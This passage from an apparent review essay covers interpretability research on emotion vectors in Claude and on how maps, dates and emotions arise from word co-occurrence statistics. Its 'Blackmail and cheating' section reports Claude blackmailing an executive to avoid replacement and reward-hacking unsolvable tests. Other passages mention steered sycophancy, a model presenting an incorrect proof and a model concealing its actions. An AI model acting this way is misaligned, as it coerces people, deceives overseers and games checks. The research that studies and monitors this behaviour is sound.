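Even with the emotion words banned, the stories contain other wording that gives the emotion away. In the published samples, nervous characters repeatedly wipe their palms on their jeans, and hands shake in stories about several different emotions. A vector computed from such stories could partly detect physical details like sweaty palms rather than the emotion itself.

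The researchers therefore wrote 12 short messages to Claude that evoke an emotion mostly by describing plain events. In one, someone is breaking into the writer's apartment and the writer's phone is nearly dead. In another, the writer's daughter has just taken her first steps. The matching vectors generally responded strongly. The "loving" vector responded to all 12 messages, probably because Claude was about to reply with sympathy. The messages contain fewer stock phrases than the stories, although a few give strong hints, such as "I want to scream".

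The Tylenol prompts are a stricter test because only the number changes. When a person reports taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" score rises and the "calm" score falls as the dose becomes dangerous. In the version where the person feels great and wants more, the "terrified" scores for 1,000 and 8,000 mg differ only in later layers, after the model has combined the number with the rest of the message. A detector of emotional words could not produce these differences, which depend on recognizing that 8,000 mg of Tylenol is dangerous and connecting that danger with fear.

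It is less clear whose fear this is. The person in the message is cheerful, so the score doesn't reflect their mood. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the score to the model's assessment of the situation, so the vector could represent either fear or just danger.

The vectors also respond to situations unlike those in the stories. The researchers looked through more than 6,000 transcripts of tests on Claude. In one, the "surprised" score jumped when a user asked about an attached contract and Claude found no attachment. In another, the "desperate" score rose during a long programming session, when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The researchers picked these examples from the 50 highest-scoring transcripts for each vector, so the examples are better evidence of how widely a vector can apply than of how reliably it does.

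### Two axes and ten clusters

The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounts for 26% of the variation among them and correlates with human ratings of valence (0.81). The second accounts for 15% and correlates with human ratings of arousal (0.66), though in some layers arousal corresponds to a mixture of the second and third components.

These two axes account for less than half of the variation, and some of the rest probably separates fear from anger. When the researchers grouped the vectors into ten clusters, the words for anger and the words for fear were in different ones. A few groupings are odd. "Amazed" and "disgusted" were both in the cluster with fear, and "proud" was in a cluster with "greedy" and "vindictive".

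Sofroniew and colleagues treat all this only as a sanity check, since a much simpler system might arrange the emotions in a similar way. Stronger evidence comes from what the vectors track during a conversation and what happens when someone changes them.

### Whose emotion the vectors track

The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the words Claude is reading or about to write. The researchers tested this with messages where a good reply would not share the user's mood, such as one from someone who had just put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The scores just before Claude's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores during it, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the end of the user's message. So by the time the reply starts, the vectors have largely switched from the user's emotion to the tone of Claude's answer.

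Early layers respond to individual words, and later ones respond more to what the words mean in context. If someone writes that they are not feeling an emotion, the early layers respond to the emotion word much as they would without the "not", but by the late layers that response has dropped to near zero.

Claude also tracks different people's emotions separately. In 16 scenarios, two people had different emotions. When the text later referred to a calm friend as "her", the "calm" score rose again in the later layers, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. Claude's ability to attach different emotions to different people and retrieve the right one is a modest example of the free combination that Gareth Evans required of concepts.

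The researchers tested whether Claude represents its own emotions in a special way by generating dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each assigned a random emotion. They computed one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. The vectors for the present speaker were nearly the same whether the person or the assistant was speaking, but almost perpendicular to the vectors for the other speaker. "This speaker is angry" and "the other speaker is angry" therefore have separate directions, and an activation can score high on one and low on the other. This would let a model keep track of an angry customer and a calm assistant at the same time.

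The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the two parties "Person 1" and "Person 2", and they found no emotion vectors reserved for Claude. One would expect this of a general concept of grief, but not of grief itself. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some Claude-specific vectors, partly because they worked from invented stories and dialogues rather than Claude's own behaviour.

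The other-speaker vectors also seem to contain a reaction to that speaker's emotion. Adding the vector for an angry speaker made Claude apologize, and adding the one for a frightened speaker made it offer reassurance. The present-speaker vectors most similar to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry" and "guilty". Across all the emotions, the more agitated the other speaker, the calmer the matching reaction tended to be, with a correlation of −0.47. This could reflect something Claude has learned about conversation. It could also come from the dialogues, because Claude wrote them and may have written more convincing ones when the two emotions it was given fit together.

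### The search for a lasting emotional state

The emotion vectors change with the text, whereas a person who has just had terrible news is usually still sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a different representation that would show a character's emotion at every token, even when the character was talking about something else.

They generated texts in which an introduction stated how a character felt. They then trained a classifier to identify that emotion, out of 15 possibilities, from Claude's activations while the character was speaking or writing. These are its accuracies on the tenth of the texts that the researchers kept out of its training:

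| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story about a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the generated texts rather than a lasting state, although it did better on held-out texts than the 7% or so expected from guessing. On ordinary documents, its scores were very low, and the passages that scored highest had little discernible emotional content. Testing on held-out texts couldn't reveal the problem because those texts were generated from the same instructions as the rest. Testing a latitude probe on new cities has the same weakness if the cities are all in familiar countries.

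This negative result doesn't rule out a lasting emotional state in Claude, because the search would have missed any state that a linear classifier can't read. But a transformer may not need such a state, because attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant. If a story establishes that Marta is grieving, the model can look that up when she next speaks. Claude could seem to stay in one mood throughout a conversation by repeatedly looking up similar information. Sofroniew and colleagues add that it may be wrong to require persistence of a transformer, since that requirement comes from how brains work.

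The search also led the researchers to vectors for "deflected" emotion, which represent unexpected outward calm rather than hidden emotions. When they added the vector for deflected fear to a story about a man whose creditor had threatened to kill him, the man said he wasn't afraid of anything. The vectors for deflected and ordinary fear also point in quite different directions, and the same is true of other emotions.

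### Choosing between activities

The researchers next tested whether the vectors affect Claude's choices. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo rating, a score used to rank chess players based on whom they beat. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

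Activities that raised the "blissful" score tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. The researchers then added emotion vectors while Claude read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, the effect of adding a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with that vector's earlier correlation with Claude's preferences.

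This is good evidence that something about the vectors affects Claude's choices, but the added vectors were half as long as a typical activation, which is a very large change. When the researchers added "blissful" at that strength and asked Claude what it is like to defraud elderly people, it wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from Claude misreading the option. The vectors that tracked preference best were also mostly the pleasant ones, and a vector's valence was strongly linked to how well it tracked preference (0.76). The experiment is therefore better evidence that Claude uses a general distinction between pleasant and unpleasant than that it has 35 separate emotion concepts.

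The "blissful" and "hostile" scores correlated with preference about equally well across layers, but adding the vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers. This is another example of how decoding information from a layer does not show that the model uses it there.

### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail experiment, Claude plays Alex, an assistant that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system, and that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test.

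In one transcript from a similar scenario, the "desperate" score first rose when Claude read Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. It was high again when Claude reasoned that it had only seven minutes left to act and decided to threaten Kyle. The same vector evidently applied to both Kyle and the character Claude was playing.

The researchers also studied programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. In one, Claude had to write a function that adds up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function managed. The numbers in the tests were evenly spaced, so Claude could pass by using a formula:

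sum = n/2 × (first number + last number)

where n is how many numbers there are. In one such attempt, Claude's function checked at most ten numbers for even spacing and then applied the formula, so it would return wrong totals for lists that become irregular later on. AI researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

The table shows how often Claude blackmailed Kyle or cheated on this task when the researchers added or subtracted a vector 5% as long as a typical activation:

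| Change to the activations | Blackmail | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Results for all seven programming tasks were similar. At twice the strength used in the table, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers subtracted "desperate" to about 70% when they added it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% to about 10%.

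The changes in the table were a tenth of the size of those in the preference experiment, so they are less likely to have garbled what Claude was reading. General damage would also not explain why adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects. However, the results for the two vectors are not entirely independent. "Desperate" is among the words that the "calm" vector makes least likely, so adding calm probably also subtracts some desperation.

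Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain the results. Adding anger raised the rate at lower strengths but reduced it at higher ones, when Claude exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" raised the rate, and Claude then expressed fewer moral doubts. These differences suggest that the vectors carry information about particular emotions, and they fit common ideas about how those emotions affect people.

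In the programming tasks, adding the "desperate" vector could make Claude cheat without any sign of emotion in its writing, whereas subtracting the "calm" vector produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." The cheating without visible emotion is more informative, because a vector that only made emotional words more likely would have changed Claude's tone but not its solution. The "desperate" vector seems to connect situations in which options are running out with the kinds of things people do in them, which Piantadosi and Hill would call part of the concept's role. A probe or a map of emotions can't show this connection.

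### Flattery and harshness

In other tests, users made unlikely claims, such as being able to paint events before they happen. By default, Claude suggested coincidence and proposed sealing a dated painting to test the idea. With "loving" added, it told the user not to fear the gift and to paint with intention. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

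Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" generally made Claude more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't. Subtracting them made it less sycophantic but needlessly harsh. A change that reduced blackmail and cheating therefore also increased sycophancy. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers should aim for a balance of emotions, like that of a trusted adviser who can disagree warmly, instead of making models as calm as possible.

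The researchers also say that emotion vectors are certainly not the only causes of these behaviours. Blackmail presumably involves many other representations, such as those for threats, secrets and deadlines, which they did not try to identify.

### What later training changed

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to act as an assistant. The researchers compared Claude before and after this stage by measuring the same emotion vectors just before each reply. The two versions had similar patterns of scores, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones.

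The further training raised the scores for subdued emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". When asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the earlier version answered that it had no strong fear of being shut down. The later version's answer described "something unsettling about obsolescence", and its "brooding" score was much higher.

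The changes were nearly the same on neutral and difficult prompts (r = 0.90), so the training seems to have shifted Claude's general tone, not just its responses to upsetting questions. This assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions, which the researchers did not test directly. If it does, the further training mostly changed when Claude applies its emotion concepts and had less effect on the concepts themselves.

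### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and behaves as a person would under the influence of an emotion, and that its internal representation of the emotion concept helps cause this. They compare Claude to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

The researchers deny that this shows Claude feels anything. They also list differences from human emotion. Claude has no heartbeat or hormones, and they found no emotional state that lasts from one token to the next. People experience their own emotions from a single point of view, but Claude uses the same vectors for itself, users and fictional characters. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also argues that the strongest evidence so far is for emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

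The term is still easy to misread. Some philosophers hold that any state that plays the whole role of fear is fear, so they would take "functional fear" to mean real fear. Claude's vectors play only part of that role. This doesn't matter much for whether models form general concepts, because having a concept of fear doesn't require being afraid.

### Emotions or situations?

The vectors might also represent something other than emotions. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that Claude may represent the situations it is in, such as having few options left or being under observation. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from stories about desperate characters would partly match the representation of having few options. Adding the vector would then change Claude's behaviour even if Claude had no separate representation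 of desperation.

The emotion vectors could miss plenty of information about what Claude is doing. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how few options remain and one for how closely someone is watching. Desperate characters differ from others mainly in the first number, so the "desperate" vector is (1, 0). When Claude hides something from an observer, its activation might be (0, 3). The "desperate" score is then 0 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 0, even though the activation represents someone watching closely.

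Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the settings in their stories may have affected the vectors. Peiris replies that the problem is more basic, because any method that starts from human emotion words will find whatever accompanies those words. Using the same topics for every emotion only partly helps. A desperate tenant in a story probably has less money and less time than a calm one, even if both have received an eviction notice. The Tylenol result also fits Peiris's view, since activation of the "terrified" vector rose for a cheerful person in a dangerous situation.

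Some of Peiris's other arguments are less persuasive. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, Claude should have sounded desperate. But people can be desperate without showing it, and in the blackmail experiment Claude's reasoning did become frantic when the researchers added "desperate". Peiris also writes that adding desperation changed the tone of Claude's output and not its behaviour, but the reverse happened in the programming tasks.

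Anthropic's report on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, provides further evidence. According to Peiris, that model's "desperate" score rose while it tried to prove something unprovable and fell once it settled on a trivial approach. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this hard to explain if the vectors represent emotions, because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong. A better argument is that vectors for "paranoia", an emotional state, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model less likely to take destructive actions. This suggests that something they share, such as caution, caused the effect.

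The two explanations may also overlap. On appraisal theory, representing someone as having few options, high stakes and little time is already much of what representing desperation involves. One way to test the explanations separately would be to describe people who are in the same situation but feel differently about it, such as a tenant who is frantic about being evicted and another who had been hoping for a reason to leave. If the "desperate" score were equally high for both tenants, the vector would be tracking the situation, whereas a high score for only the frantic tenant would mean it was tracking the emotion.

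Peiris proposes a different test, using episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. Anthropic's report analyses these with sparse autoencoder features for concealment and manipulation, but gives no scores for the emotion vectors. If those scores stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, the emotion vectors would be failing to detect important behaviour, a serious problem for Anthropic's suggestion that developers could watch for spikes in desperation as a warning of bad behaviour. It would not show that the "desperate" vector represents something other than desperation, since a model can presumably hide things without being desperate.

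More steering experiments alone are unlikely to settle whether a vector represents an emotion. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) questions the common assumption that the effect of adding a vector reveals what that vector normally does in the model. For example, a vector for desperation and a vector for having run out of options could both make Claude cheat.

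## Where the structure comes from

Sofroniew and colleagues suspected that a much simpler system would arrange the emotions they studied similarly to Claude. Researchers can test this kind of suspicion by looking for maps, dates and emotions in word counts alone. If the counts contain a map, finding one inside Llama-2 is less surprising, although Llama-2 might still use it in ways that a table of counts cannot.

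### Maps from newspapers and novels

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph of samples from three mid-1990s newspapers. They compressed the counts into 300 numbers per word. Two cities got similar numbers if their names appeared in similar contexts, even if no paragraph mentioned both. Louwerse and Zwaan then used a standard procedure to place 50 large American cities in two dimensions, so that cities with similar numbers lay close together.

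The resulting maps were rough, but they did correlate with the true map. The overall correlation was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average map scored 0.56, although the students did much better than the newspapers on longitude and latitude measured separately. Some of the newspapers' errors came from the names, as "New York" was very similar to "New Orleans" and fairly similar to "new car".

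News stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which could have linked cities in the same state. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on a trillion-word collection. They counted only how often two cities appeared within a few words of each other, and got a correlation of 0.32.

These scores are far below Llama-2's, but the procedure received no coordinates, so they can't be the source of its map, as they can with a probe. Like any map made from distances alone, it can't distinguish north from south. The maps also differed by newspaper, and the *Los Angeles Times* gave the largest errors of the three for cities in the West, its own region.

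Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, predicted the longitude and latitude of places in Middle-earth from how often they appeared together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. People who read the texts and people who memorized a map placed the cities in similar positions, but these counts predicted the readers' estimates better than the map learners'. So people may learn some geography from the same patterns in text.

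In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) showed that such methods work out the map mostly from how often two cities appear together, and make little use of what the text says about directions. They invented maps of 20 cities and generated 10,000 statements about each map, such as "B is north of A". When every pair of cities appeared equally often, the usual methods mostly failed, even though the statements covered every pair. GloVe, a popular method, scored 0.06 on a map of randomly placed cities. When nearby cities appeared together more often, its score rose to 0.88.

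*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) concludes that a map does not strictly require spatial computation. That seems right about how a map can arise, but it leaves open whether a language model, which processes sentences, gets its map the same way.

### Word vectors against Llama-2

GloVe and similar methods produce static word embeddings, which give each word a single list of numbers based on the words it appears near. "Sharp" has the same list in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, and fitted to these lists the same kind of probe they had fitted to Llama-2. For a name of several words, Barenholtz averaged the lists of its words.

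A second comparison used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate list for each Wikipedia article. It can therefore distinguish two places that share a name, which an average of word vectors cannot. These are the results for test items that have such an entry:

| Source of the numbers | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
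| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

Averaged word vectors account for about half of the variation, and the article vectors match Llama-2 on years of death to within the margin of error. That comparison slightly favors the article vectors, as Barenholtz acknowledges, because each one is already matched to the right person or place. On places, the article vectors and Pythia have nearly the same R², but the typical error of the article vectors is twice as large. Pythia probably puts most places fairly close to where they belong and a few very far away, whereas the errors of the article vectors are spread more evenly.

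Barenholtz also looked at which words account for the geographic structure. Places farther east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", places farther west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern places are closer to "dengue", though none of these words is a coordinate.

The comparison strengthens the worry about country labels. Across all test places, guessing the average latitude of each place's true country would give an R² of 0.96, higher than the probe's R² on Llama-2-7B. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that most of Llama-2's advantage comes from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century.

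However, another of Barenholtz's tests counts against the idea that Llama-2 has nothing except country labels. Barenholtz removed everything from its activations that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Within countries, the new probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with true latitude and 0.53 with longitude. A model that stored only countries would have scored zero. The first probe did worse because almost all the variation it was trying to explain lies between countries, so it had little reason to attend to anything finer. Removing what GloVe could predict about positions within countries lowered the two correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so word associations of this simple kind explain only part of the finer geography. (Some of it could still come from the states and provinces in some of the names.)

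Probes did poorly on whole groups left out of their training data. When Barenholtz held out an entire continent, the probes on every representation did worse than guessing the average position. When Barenholtz held out each of five long periods in turn, the probes for dates reached an R² of 0.19 on Llama-2 and 0.11 on Pythia, and fell below zero on the static word vectors. Dates are therefore the one case in which probes generalised to unseen groups, though weakly, on the language models but not on the word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark's results on held-out centuries looked better, probably because a date that is in the right order but off by 200 years affects proximity error less than it affects R².

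### Emotions from word vectors

Anthropic did not release its emotion stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another researcher had generated with the same instructions and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The stories covered 12 emotions without naming them. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each story, ignoring word order, and then computed a direction for each emotion as Sofroniew and colleagues had.

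On topics not used to fit the directions, this method assigned 41 to 51% of the stories to the right emotion, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one. Directions made only from the vectors for the emotions' names got 28 to 33% right. So stories written without the word "desperate" still contain vocabulary related to desperation, such as arrests and lost jobs. The same was true of ordinary Reddit comments. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym barely changed the scores.

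Barenholtz cites a 2017 study by Hollis and colleagues that recovered human ratings of valence and arousal from static word vectors. An axis from pleasant to unpleasant in Claude is therefore roughly what one would expect from word associations.

Word vectors do worse when sentences have similar wording but different meanings. Tagliabue and colleagues reported a direction for pain in 25 open language models, and Barenholtz tested their sentences with static word vectors too. These separated pain from most of the comparison sentences but often failed to separate it from intense positive experiences, a distinction the language models did make. An average of word vectors also cannot represent that 8,000 mg of Tylenol is dangerous and 1,000 mg is not. Barenholtz says that this comparison cannot address the dose and steering experiments, and that those experiments are the most likely to provide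 evidence about the model itself.

### Why distances become circles and curves

Word counts contain maps for a mathematical reason. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved that certain shapes must appear whenever the chance that two words occur together depends only on the distance between the things they name.

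Static embedding methods work, approximately, from a table with one entry for each pair of words:

M(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is how often words i and j appear near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each appears at all. The entry is zero if the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Suppose that four months have these entries:

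| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| April | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| July | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| October | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Any two months that are three apart get a 2, and any two that are six apart get a 1. Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right.

The embedding method finds the main components of this table. A component is a pattern, with one number for each month, that gives a multiple of itself when multiplied by the table. For the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), multiplying each number in January's row by the matching number in the pattern and adding the products gives 4 − 1 = 3. The same calculation gives 2 − 2 = 0 for April, 1 − 4 = −3 for July and 2 − 2 = 0 for October. The result, (3, 0, −3, 0), is three times the pattern, so the pattern is a component of size 3. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is another component of size 3.

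Each month's coordinates are its entries in the patterns, once each pattern has been scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its size. For these two patterns, that gives

January (1.22, 0), April (0, 1.22), July (−1.22, 0), October (0, −1.22)

which are four points on a circle, in calendar order. The table contained only how often the months appeared together.

There are two more components. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has size 9, but it gives every month the same coordinate, so subtracting the average removes it. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has size 1 and gives coordinates of 0.5 and −0.5. It raises January and July slightly and lowers April and October, which bends the circle into a saddle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) calls such shapes "Pringles", after the crisps.

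With all twelve months, the patterns are waves that go round the year a whole number of times. If C(d) is the entry for two months d apart, the wave that goes round k times has size

λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12), summed over d = 0 to 11

and, for k from 1 to 5, month t gets the coordinates

√(λₖ/6) · cos(2πkt/12) and √(λₖ/6) · sin(2πkt/12).

The slowest wave, which produces the circle, is the largest as long as C falls off smoothly with distance. Faster waves add smaller ripples.

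Unlike months, years don't wrap around. Without October, the table's remaining three rows and columns can stand for 1900, 1950 and 2000. The pattern (1, 0, −1) still has size 3, and it puts the years in order. Once the average is removed, the other pattern is (1, −2, 1), which pushes 1950 to one side and bends the line into an arch. The table doesn't show which end is later, because (−1, 0, 1) fits equally well. The same ambiguity arose with north and south in the newspapers.

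For a long run of years, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the gap in time. In that case the nth wave has the amplitude

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²) )

where kₙ is how fast the wave oscillates and σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The amplitude shrinks as kₙ grows, so slow waves dominate here too.

A probe can then recover a date by adding up waves until they approximate a straight line. The theory predicts that the probe's squared error falls in proportion to 1/r for years and 1/√r for places, where r is the number of components it uses. This may explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could rank places and dates with a few components but needed many more to give actual values. The theory also suggests that a few examples from the two ends should be enough to order everything between them. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals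 from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtracted the embeddings of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis in commercial text-embedding models. They report that this axis orders American presidents' annual addresses to Congress rather accurately.

The predicted shapes matched those found in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. The agreement was only qualitative for the 48 contiguous US states, for which the theory has no exact formula. The proofs cover static embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues say that a theory of language models would also have to explain how the models use context. For example, the arrangement of the months in the models' activations becomes more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

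*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* proves a similar result for symmetries other than those of calendars and maps. It predicts the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of musical keys, from how often different major and minor chords occur together.

### Removing the evidence that months are neighbours

The circle does not come only from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set the counts for every pair of months to zero in a table of 25,000 words built from Wikipedia. The months (excluding "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and the embeddings came close to reproducing the deleted counts.

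The order survived because thousands of other words depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" did not restore it.

Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year, which makes each word more or less likely. If word i is commonest at time tᵢ, then

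P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and falls off on either side. Averaging over the year gives a table that depends only on the gap between tᵢ and tⱼ, which is the condition the proof needs. The twelve months supply 144 of the table's 625 million entries, so losing those entries hardly changes the main components.

The phrase "surface statistics" is less clear than it sounds. The embedding method only counts words, yet it recovers a relation between January and February from text that never mentions them together. It can do this because the seasons influenced what people wrote.

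### Facts that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 often identified City 50337 as Paris from distances and directions, which is hard to explain by counting how often words appear together. The known cities were all far away, so sharing a sentence with City 50337 said little about which ones were nearer, and the model had to use the numbers. A distance of about 5,800 km from New York puts the city somewhere on a circle around New York, and a distance of about 9,700 km from Tokyo narrows that to at most two points. The static methods in Avery and colleagues' study mostly failed to use stated information of this kind.

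In the same project, a model trained on individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and one trained on input-output pairs could often define the function that produced them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes these results as induction, in which a model infers a common pattern from scattered observations in its training data. As with Paris, though, the models already had the concept of a biased coin and only had to link the hidden value to it.

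Prompts can test whether a model picks up an arrangement that was not in its training text. *ICLR* (2025) gave Llama 3 long sequences of words produced by walks through an invented network of ordinary words, where "car" might be next to "apple" and "bird". As the prompt got longer, the words' activations took on the network's layout, shortly before the model became good at predicting the next step.

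*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) hid the arrangement further. The walk took place on a grid of 16 positions, but the model received only words, and each position could produce any of four words. The researchers withheld some pairs of words from neighbouring positions until the end. The model gave different scores to words from neighbouring and non-neighbouring positions, and its activations changed for the withheld pairs in the same way as for the others. As with the months, two words that never appeared side by side could still share neighbours, so a form of counting within the prompt might be enough to explain this, though the grid itself is not in the training text.

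The clearest example of a model forming a representation from scratch is a small transformer that Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of legal Othello moves in *Emergent World Representations*. Each move names a square, such as D3, and the lists don't show the board or which pieces a move flips. Using probes, the researchers could still decode from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. When they edited the activations so that the probes decoded a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the new board.

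The first researchers needed nonlinear probes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that linear probes worked well if they were trained to classify each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model evidently had a concept of the board, but not quite the one the first researchers had looked for.

But a model can predict moves well without having a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' answers, it contained streets that do not and could not exist, some of which ran over the top of others. The models also performed badly when forced to take detours. In the same kind of tests on Othello, a model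 trained on random games did better than one trained on championship games, perhaps because random play covers many more positions.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, researchers could swap a taxi model's intersections, but those edits tested one step at a time, so they don't show that the model has a single consistent map. A model can use its location correctly at nearly every step without having a map that is consistent across all of them. Such inconsistencies are less likely when the routes or games in the training data are more varied. Web text contains much more varied information about London than about a village in Kenya.

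### What text leaves out

Some things affect writing much less than the seasons do. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared ratings of about 4,400 words by language models and people. An earlier version of the comparison appeared in 2023 as *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* The models agreed well with people on features such as valence and arousal, less well on sensory features such as smell, and worst on motor features, such as how much one uses the hand or foot. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features.

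This fits the co-occurrence account. If many words vary with a property, as they do with season, country and mood, that property will be among the main components. Motor features affect few words, so the gap is probably a matter of degree.

Another kind of gap is in how the structure corresponds to the world. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a few examples of small text grids, each with one cell marked and a word describing its position. The largest model could then often use direction words that were not in the examples, and it could do something similar for colours given as numbers.

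The model might have read about grids and colour codes during training. To test this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the world, so that every direction word pointed somewhere new but the relations among the words stayed the same. The largest model still did reasonably well. It did much worse when they destroyed those relations by shuffling the direction words at random. The model seems to have used its knowledge of how the directions relate to one another, and a few examples were enough to show it which way was which. A few such examples would also be enough to orient the newspapers' flipped map correctly.

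### Which kinds of absence the evidence supports

The evidence bears differently on the four meanings of "absent from the training data".

The training text describes Lisbon and grief but doesn't contain the city or the feeling itself. Patel and Pavlick show that a model may need little help to connect its direction words to a grid, but they gave the model that grid as text. Whether such a connection counts as reference depends on the dispute over grounding, which better maps won't resolve.

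There is good evidence that models can work out values that no document states. The strongest examples are City 50337 for language models and Othello for a model trained from scratch. The months example shows that even simple counting can fill in a missing relation. All of these inferences are limited to what the text determines, and the New York taxi models show that a model can fall far short of even that.

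The strongest support is for a dimension that the text doesn't name. The derivation doesn't use the words "season", "latitude" or "valence", so an ordered axis would appear whether or not the text contained them. This removes much of the doubt raised by the psychology textbooks in Claude's training data, since nothing suggests that the valence axis needed them.

The Othello model is an example of a model forming a concept it has no word for, since its vocabulary consists only of moves and has no term for a piece or its owner. However, it is not a language model in the ordinary sense. In language models, the evidence for such concepts is still mostly Claude's "deflected emotion", which nobody has compared with static word vectors.

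### Explained, or explained away?

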